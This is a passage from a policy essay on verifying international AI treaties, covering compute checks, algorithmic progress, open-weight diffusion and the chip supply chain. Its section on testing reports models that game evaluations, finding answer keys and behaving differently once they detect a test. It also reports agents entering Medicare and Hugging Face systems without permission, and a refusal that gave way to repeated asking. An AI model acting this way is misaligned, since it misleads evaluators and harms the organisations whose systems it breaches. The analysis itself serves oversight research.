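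These features protect customers from hackers. Under a treaty, they would have to resist a government that controls the building, employs the engineers and may be able to direct the company that designed the chip. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its rival AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

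Inspectors could avoid relying on the chips by attaching their own devices. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and a program checks the sample against the declared work. But some connections are inside the same package as the chips, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the industry's most advanced hardware.

Another method has inspectors repeat part of the training. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, load the weights from the start of each, train on the declared data, and see whether they get approximately the weights saved at the end. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

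1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, repeating 60 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. This calculation assumes that a false interval always fails the check, but a developer may be able to fake records that pass. Inspectors and the developer would also need a computer that both trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre where the inspectors supply and run the machines while the inspected state controls what leaves the room.

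Repeating declared computation cannot reveal undeclared computation, so sensors would estimate the chips' total computation. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent. Over 100 days, that error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, or about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than four times a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. The same percentage error could hide more computation at larger sites. Baker and colleagues accept that such sensors suit rules under which a small undeclared share would not matter much.

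The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini named 1,254, which gives a rough idea of how many employees might notice a violation. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small group of vetted people, and AI may reduce the number of people needed. A country with weak intelligence services would have to trust countries with stronger ones, for instance by assuming that the United States would monitor China out of self-interest.

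The technical methods that treaties need most are among the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring and physical inspections are available now. Built-in meters that count a chip's operations, and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop built-in mechanisms and four more years before enough chips have them. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2035. Until then, governments would still depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way of checking reported training compute.

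There has been some progress since Baker and colleagues wrote. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's inputs and outputs as evidence of how its chips were used, but does not address undeclared clusters. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a method that would let an outsider confirm which model produced a particular answer, and rates it as near-term. Google already sells computing services with the protection this method needs, but had not built it into the service customers use to query its Gemini models.

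Some rules would need much more intrusive checks than a compute ceiling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on certain kinds of AI research, which might need only small clusters. Its suggestions include reviewing the algorithms in training code, examining the training data, and scanning AI models' inputs and outputs. Automated checks could keep much of this information private, but the parties would still have to accept software that reads their engineers' work.

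Under the Montreal Protocol, countries could report tonnages and take air samples without revealing many secrets. Total compute would also be fairly harmless to report, but the methods for checking it come close to exposing what developers most want to hide.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better instruments can make a treaty harder to negotiate. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's point that the information needed to verify compliance can also reveal weaknesses.

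His example is a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each must declare in advance, and let the other monitor, any training run above a set amount of compute on the chips that the agreement covers. Neither has to stop, and each gains only warning of what the other is doing. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that show any tampering, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something didn't match.

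To check a declared run, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same data could also show how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better analysis makes each piece of data more useful for both verification and intelligence gathering. A series of simple compliance reports, combined with satellite images and hiring data, could reveal a laboratory's schedule. A government also has to worry about what future software will find in data it hands over today.

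Fear of spying leads each state to release less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Inspectors can meet it only with more access, which increases the fear of spying.

A better inspection tool could prevent a deal if it also reveals more secrets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the watching state needs a 22 per cent chance of detecting a violation and the watched state will give up at most 50 units of secret information. If each inspection adds 2 percentage points to the chance of detection and reveals 4 units, the watching state needs at least 11 inspections and the watched state can tolerate 12, so they can agree. If new software lets each inspection add 3 points but reveal 7 units, the watching state needs only 8 inspections, but the watched state can tolerate at most 7, so they cannot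 agree.

The result depends on which effect grows faster. If the software added 3 points and still revealed only 4 units, the two sides could agree on anything from 8 to 12 inspections. Daley therefore wants designers to work on what he calls filterability, the inspected state's ability to confirm exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The missile sensor in the INF Treaty did something similar by checking only one thing about each missile. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure on six small verification tasks, but Daley considers them unproven against a determined state.

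His main evidence comes from the talks on banning nuclear tests. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, and no instrument could determine whether three inspections were enough, because that depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

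Later nuclear history is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that all the strongest verification systems had followed weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type. Daley's cycle, in which distrust keeps shrinking inspectors' access, therefore does not always hold. But these inspections were mostly simple measurements of weapons and materials, and counting missiles did not teach inspectors how to build better ones.

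Daley also assumes that both governments want warning. A country that expects its lead to last has little reason to announce its next training run. Warning must also come early, because if the secretariat discovers an undeclared run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it can no longer prevent the run.

### Does compute take AI out of the dead zone?

Large training runs look like an exception to Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion that AI belongs in the dead zone. According to Ansari, the usual case for regulating compute is that outsiders can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, and anyone can count it. If a ceiling applied to every large run, inspectors would also not have to judge which runs were military.

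Inspections would still risk exposing secrets, because the same cluster may run commercial services, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A compute treaty would therefore resemble the treaties on warships, which spies could check from outside, more than those on nuclear plants. States could limit how many chips a country owned or how large a data centre could be, and use satellites and sales records as a rough check. However, such a limit would also restrict hospitals, search engines and everyone else who uses the chips. A limit on training alone would do much less economic harm, but checking it would require access to the data centre.

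Compute is also a less direct measure of harm than CFC tonnage was, and any fixed ceiling on it becomes less useful as methods improve. Developers can improve a model after its main training run, transfer abilities to it from a larger model, or give it more compute when it answers. Daley points out that this last method can produce new abilities without a new training run. A ceiling on training would miss these improvements even if everyone obeyed it.

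Developers may not always need a single large site to train a model. Ansari reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, so developers cannot yet use this method to avoid a limit on the largest training runs.

So compute probably takes the largest training runs out of the dead zone, but only for now and only for treaties whose parties accept some intrusion. It does not do the same for small models or for the use of existing models. Daley similarly calls training compute a defensible warning sign but not a permanent measure of capability.

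### What tests can establish about a model

A treaty could try to limit models' abilities directly, for example by requiring that no model be able to carry out a particular dangerous task. Parties would then need a test that gave roughly the same result no matter who ran it.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has one of the best-known general measures of AI capability. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and has a model attempt them. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

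In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had often cheated by exploiting the tests instead of doing the tasks. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a treaty had banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, the legality of GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how inspectors scored cheating.

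Strong models also exceed the range that current tests can measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Longer tasks would help, but they require estimates of how long people need to complete them, and those estimates are uncertain too. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the 50 per cent horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

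A model's performance in one area is a poor guide to its performance in another. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. A good score in programming is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to help make a pathogen, which might matter more for a treaty.

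A model may also behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring how well models can tell that they are being tested, a model may behave better because it has detected the test, or worse because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while answering hard web-research questions, worked out which published benchmark they came from and found the answer key. In one of Anthropic's safety evaluations, a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9 per cent of transcripts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals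 its developer intended, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots and were given hazardous tasks. Where the models' written reasoning was visible, it mentioned a possible test in 19 per cent of cases when they answered once, and in 6 per cent when they kept acting and receiving feedback. For one Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 per cent of the cases that mentioned a possible test were unsafe, against 39 per cent of those that did not. If that holds more widely, simulations make robots look safer than they are. But the link was not consistent. In one case a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a test, then carried out the task anyway.

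Other research has found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. The finding offers limited reassurance, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even when their reasoning never mentions evaluations. An inspector who reads only the reasoning would miss this.

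Researchers may be able to correct for models behaving differently when tested. In one experiment, they changed a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, so that it behaved in a test as it did with ordinary users. Inspectors would need access to the model's weights to do the same, so making tests more reliable in this way would require developers to disclose more.

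None of these difficulties arose with CFCs. CFC-11 has the same properties in a laboratory as in the stratosphere, and a chemist who measures them in Nairobi should get the same answer as one in Geneva.

### Tracing a harm to its source

Outsiders might still hope to hold someone responsible after a model causes damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks largely by itself) entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

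The developer therefore took about two months to find out what its agent had done. A treaty body that relied on companies' reports could not have learned of the incident any sooner, and might have had to wait about another month for the report. Three months is much shorter than the six years it took to discover the new CFC-11 emissions. But CFC-11 does its damage slowly, while someone can copy a database in minutes.

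Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to decide who is to blame for a violation. A cloud company or government should usually notice a violation on its own computers or territory before international inspectors do. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on whoever it names. If it stays silent and inspectors find out, suspicion falls on the company or government itself. But as the Medicare case shows, a company that says nothing for two months may be hiding an incident or may not know about it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Dishonest companies could exploit a rule that excused ignorance, while a rule that didn't would punish honest companies that had missed an incident.

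Better records would help investigators in some cases. If companies signed their models' outputs as *Beyond Training* describes, investigators could confirm that a particular model had written a piece of malicious code, provided they had the signature. Logs of everything entering and leaving a data centre might let them check whether an attack had started there. Neither method would work against someone running an open-weight model on private machines, since nobody would be keeping the records.

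Researchers traced the CFC-11 to eastern China without needing any Chinese company to admit producing it. The Montreal Protocol makes each government responsible for production on its territory, so the parties did not need to name a factory before asking China to act. A cyberattack, by contrast, can pass through computers in several countries, and the last of them may have no connection to the people responsible. Even if investigators identified the AI model involved, they would still have to find out whether a government, a company or a customer had directed it, or whether it had done something nobody had asked for.

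## Diffusion: how fast the ability spreads

Open-weight models run on private machines leave investigators few records, so a treaty's chances of success depend partly on how fast the ability to build or copy a dangerous model spreads.

As more states gain an ability, a treaty needs more members to cover every state that has it, and any of them might break it. If each member had, to use an invented figure, a 5 per cent chance of breaking the treaty in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach that year would be just under 10 per cent with two members and 64 per cent with 20.

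A defector also does more damage if others can copy what it makes. The harm from the unreported CFC-11 was proportional to the tonnes emitted, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model makes it available to anyone, including people in states that kept to the treaty. Restricting production then does little good, because nobody needs to produce the model again.

### Know-how: the same ability for less compute

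Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, through better network designs, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before for the same ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

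The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which covered only pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and they began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability using 1,324 benchmark scores. They then assumed that

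C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold C steady while b rises by that much, log F has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing F by about 6.

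The result depends heavily on k. One family of Meta's models gives 4x a year and another gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues got 9x when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. MIRI is a research institute that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Its analyst looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with less compute than any before them. He found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16x to 60x a year, depending on how he averaged the levels. For the following year he expected a 20x fall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2x and 200x. One critic, in a comment on the full post, called MIRI's estimate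 too high but also thought the older method's 3x too low, because that method ignores training after the main run and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

The table applies these rates to an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. It assumes, as before, that each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Chips needed |
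|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 11,600 |
| 3x | 4 × 10²⁴ | 430 |
| 6x | 5 × 10²³ | 54 |
| 20x | 10²² | 2 |

A treaty with a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop covering this ability almost immediately. Even at the slowest of these rates, the training run would fit within three years in a building that looks ordinary from above.

All of these rates assume that a better method saves the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the improved components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested saved less than 10x in total, and others they found in the literature would add less than another 10x. The 2024 study had estimated that algorithms saved 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues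 attribute most of the difference to improvements that save more at larger scales. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed 8 times less compute than the earlier design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

If they are right, progress should slow as the compute requirement shrinks, and the bottom rows of the table are too pessimistic. The evidence is indirect for frontier models, because the largest transformer they tested had 29 million weights, and a trillion-weight model has about 34,000 times as many.

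Restricting compute may hold back algorithmic progress, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), because researchers have to run experiments to develop and check new methods. A limit on compute might therefore stay effective for longer, but the treaty would have to cover experiments as well as finished models. But AI systems that do more of the research could speed up algorithmic progress.

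The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and a model below that threshold has already scored nearly as well as one above it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights, having used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and open-weight models may do better on public benchmarks than in practice, but the gap in compute is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

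### Why lowering the ceiling gets harder

Regulators can lower a threshold as methods improve. The European Commission can revise the EU's figure without the full approval of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Updates are harder when states must agree on them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. If an AI treaty required everyone's agreement for each reduction, any party could block one.

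Each reduction in the ceiling would also bring more developers under the treaty. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models grows about 5x a year. After three years at that rate, frontier runs would use 125 times as much compute as now. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3x a year, matching today's frontier models would then take one twenty-seventh as much as now. A ceiling low enough to cover those models would be less than 1/3,000 of the compute used in frontier runs at that point, and many ordinary companies would be training models above it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had an easier job, because each tightening applied to an industry that was already moving to substitutes.

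*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if algorithmic progress continues unabated, governments would probably be unable to govern AI through compute, for instance once someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. *Beyond Training* points out that efficiency gains also reduce the compute a model uses to answer, so rules based on that compute would become less effective too.

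A developer who starts from someone else's weights needs far less compute than one who starts from nothing. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, further training to adapt an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train would therefore typically take less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest ceiling among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed.

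### Copies that nobody can recall

When a government closes a CFC plant, that supply stops. The stock left in old equipment shrinks every year and cannot be used to make more. Model weights do not wear out, and anyone with one copy can make another at almost no cost. A government could order websites to remove a file, but people who had already downloaded it could keep passing it on. An old model may become less dangerous as defenders learn to deal with what it can do, but its abilities remain available.

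A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor customers, block them or withdraw the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after AISI asked a few more times.

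If the best models are closed, the delay before an open-weight model matches them roughly measures how long an ability stays under someone's control. Epoch AI measured this delay for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average delay was four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

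Epoch's test favours the open models, because Epoch counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of repeated statistical samples. When Epoch required a higher central score instead, the delay was six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on Epoch's index on average, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

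Epoch gives two reasons why even the longer figures may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones, and leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

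AISI estimated that open models trailed the leading models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In multi-step simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because the test used few networks, none with active defenders. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

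AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about others. Its finding also came before open-weight models had time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

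Within cyber work, the gap depends on the skill. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the developer's own results from August. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent. On a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent, against 78 per cent for Mythos 5. Attackers have more need of the ability to build working attacks, so a single figure for the lag can make open models look more dangerous than they currently are.

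All these delays are measured from the closed model's release, so a treaty body that learned of a new ability during any internal use before then would have somewhat longer to prepare.

### Use and falling prices

How fast AI use spreads depends largely on price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 to $8 in three years. Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of the fall, and more efficient algorithms account for about 3x a year.

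It is less clear that the price of a completed task falls as fast. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a cheaper token may not mean a cheaper task. AISI's cyber tests measured both. At advertised prices, the same number of tokens cost about 71 times less with DeepSeek V4-Pro than with Claude Opus 4.5, but a completed task cost only about 45 times less ($0.28 against $12.50). GLM-5.2 had a wider advantage over Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks than on tokens, with tokens about 1.8 times cheaper and completed tasks about 2.5 times cheaper. These comparisons cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they don't measure the cost of work at the limit of a model's ability.

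Models that are cheap to run are a bigger problem for a treaty when they are open-weight, because no company can refuse the user. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. A treaty body looking for data centres would not find the computers running these models.

Poorer countries also worry about access to AI. A column in The Indian Express advises India to support oversight only if access to compute and models is fair. A treaty that slowed adoption as well as the spread of dangerous copies would probably lose these countries' support.

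### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 80 years after the first test, nine countries have them. The know-how spread much faster than the weapons. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

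A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and years of work to make. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, but Pakistan still needed about a decade before it could build a bomb. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could run the model the same day, given enough chips.

Politics also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb, among them West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection instead. Suppliers restricted exports of nuclear equipment, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a secret programme riskier. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but the treaty would have contributed less if a bomb had been as easy to copy as a file.

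The slow spread of nuclear weapons also gave members time to fix the treaty's weaknesses. China and France did not join until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The IAEA took about six years after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme to agree on wider inspection powers. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 729 over six years.

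### Does a limit still buy time?

Some people conclude from these figures that limits on AI are bound to fail. The researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Even a threshold that is adjusted over time would eventually stop working if training became cheap enough. Attackers already have useful tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

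Supporters of limits can accept all of this and still want one, because a delay is valuable if somebody uses it. If an ability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and every capable state observes a ceiling of 10²⁶, algorithmic progress would bring the ability under the ceiling in about two years at 3x a year, 15 months at 6x, and nine months at 20x. Lowering the ceiling tenfold would add the same delay again, but it would also cover many more developers. The limit would not affect abilities that open-weight models already have.

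In a related argument, AISI calls the lag between closed and open models preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In cybersecurity, defenders have many flaws to fix. According to eWeek, Z.ai says it has identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. Maintainers can repair those they learn about before attackers do.

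Fixes take time to reach users, however, and publishing one can help an attacker. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Four to seven months is long enough to write a fix, but many organisations take longer to install one.

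Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos replies that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

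Their disagreement depends on how quickly defenders can act, which differs from one harm to another. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but protection against a new pathogen may require vaccines, stockpiles and checks on the laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, which take years to arrange. The lag of a few months in today's market would help little against a pathogen, so the case for a deliberate limit is stronger for biological abilities than for cyber abilities, provided that governments use the extra time to build the defences.

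### The Chinese open-weight developers

A treaty could delay the spread only if it included the countries whose companies publish the strongest weights, and most of those companies are now Chinese. In Epoch AI's data to May 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had also released strong ones. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 11 points below Kimi K2.6.

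These developers differ in how much they restrict their models. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block attack development or offensive operations. It was the strongest open-weight model they had tested, though well behind the best American models. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By October Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model, so the restriction either ended within about two months or never applied to the weights.

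Beijing could probably enforce a limit on releasing model weights if it wanted one. The column in The Indian Express describes algorithm registries, compulsory labels and rules for generative AI, which already require companies to deal with the state before and after they launch a product. It is harder to judge whether Beijing would agree to a limit. China presents AI as a right of developing countries and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and free models support both positions. Publishing weights also helps companies that are behind the American leaders win users. China would give up more than the United States by agreeing to withhold weights, because the leading American firms already keep their best models closed.

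Washington has not asked its own companies for such a commitment either. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but so far leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web. If the two governments limited the release of models with specified dangerous abilities, the rule would bind developers in both countries without requiring them to stop training.

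Compliance with such a rule would be unusually easy to observe, because anyone can download and test published weights. Other parties might know of a breach within hours, but they could not undo it. They would also have to decide how to treat a government whose company had its weights stolen.

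## Concentration: how few actors hold the technology

A rule against releasing dangerous weights would need few signatures at first, because companies in two countries train nearly all the strongest models. This concentration makes a treaty easier, since fewer governments have to agree and inspectors have fewer sites to watch. But it can also defeat a treaty, because a country that holds most of a technology gives up the most by accepting a limit, and the limit achieves little if that country refuses.

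### Who made CFCs

The largest CFC producer was DuPont, an American chemical company that sold them as Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). These shares imply that the United States had less than half of world capacity.

Four other companies made CFCs in the United States in the 1980s. ICI made them in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany, and Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, the Soviet Union and other countries also had plants. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies built plants near large markets. Most big industrial economies therefore had their own producer, and none could cut off the others' supply.

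In the 1970s the United States, a large producer of CFCs, acted alone to limit their use. American consumer companies dropped CFCs from aerosol sprays, and the government then banned most such uses. European governments rejected that approach, and ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. American producers then had a reason to want any further limits to bind their foreign rivals too.

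The producers also had fairly little to lose. CFC prices had been flat in real terms for more than a decade, and total sales were about a billion dollars a year. By comparison, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that a single American export rule of November 2026 might cut the chip designer Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that demand from other customers would make up the difference. If Jefferies is right about the scale, that rule put more of Nvidia's revenue at risk than the entire CFC industry earned in a decade.

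### AI's supply chain, layer by layer

Making a frontier model takes a long chain of suppliers. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides this chain into 14 layers and 137 positions that a country can occupy. A few of the layers matter most for a treaty, and different companies and countries dominate each.

Printing the finest circuits on silicon requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

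Chip design is mostly American. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60 per cent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks those three companies along with AMD and Huawei, and finds that the five, all American except Huawei, account for the large majority of global capacity.

Most of the finished chips go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. The American share is rising. It was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage*.

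The same newsletter reports that China received 18 per cent of AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. The average chip in China therefore had about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. A country could stay under a treaty limit on the number of chips by replacing weak chips with strong ones, so a treaty would have to weight chips by performance, as the Montreal Protocol weights chemicals by their effect on ozone.

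The Chinese figures are also less certain than the American ones. An earlier count of large clusters by Epoch AI gave China 15 per cent of world performance in May 2025 and the United States about three-quarters. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data but cautioned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds, because they covered only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

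Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers can rent many clusters from abroad, so a cluster's location does not determine who uses it.

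A single training run can involve a developer in one country, a cloud company from a second and a data centre in a third. Liu and Turobov warn that hosting a firm's headquarters or its factory does not by itself give a government control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four.

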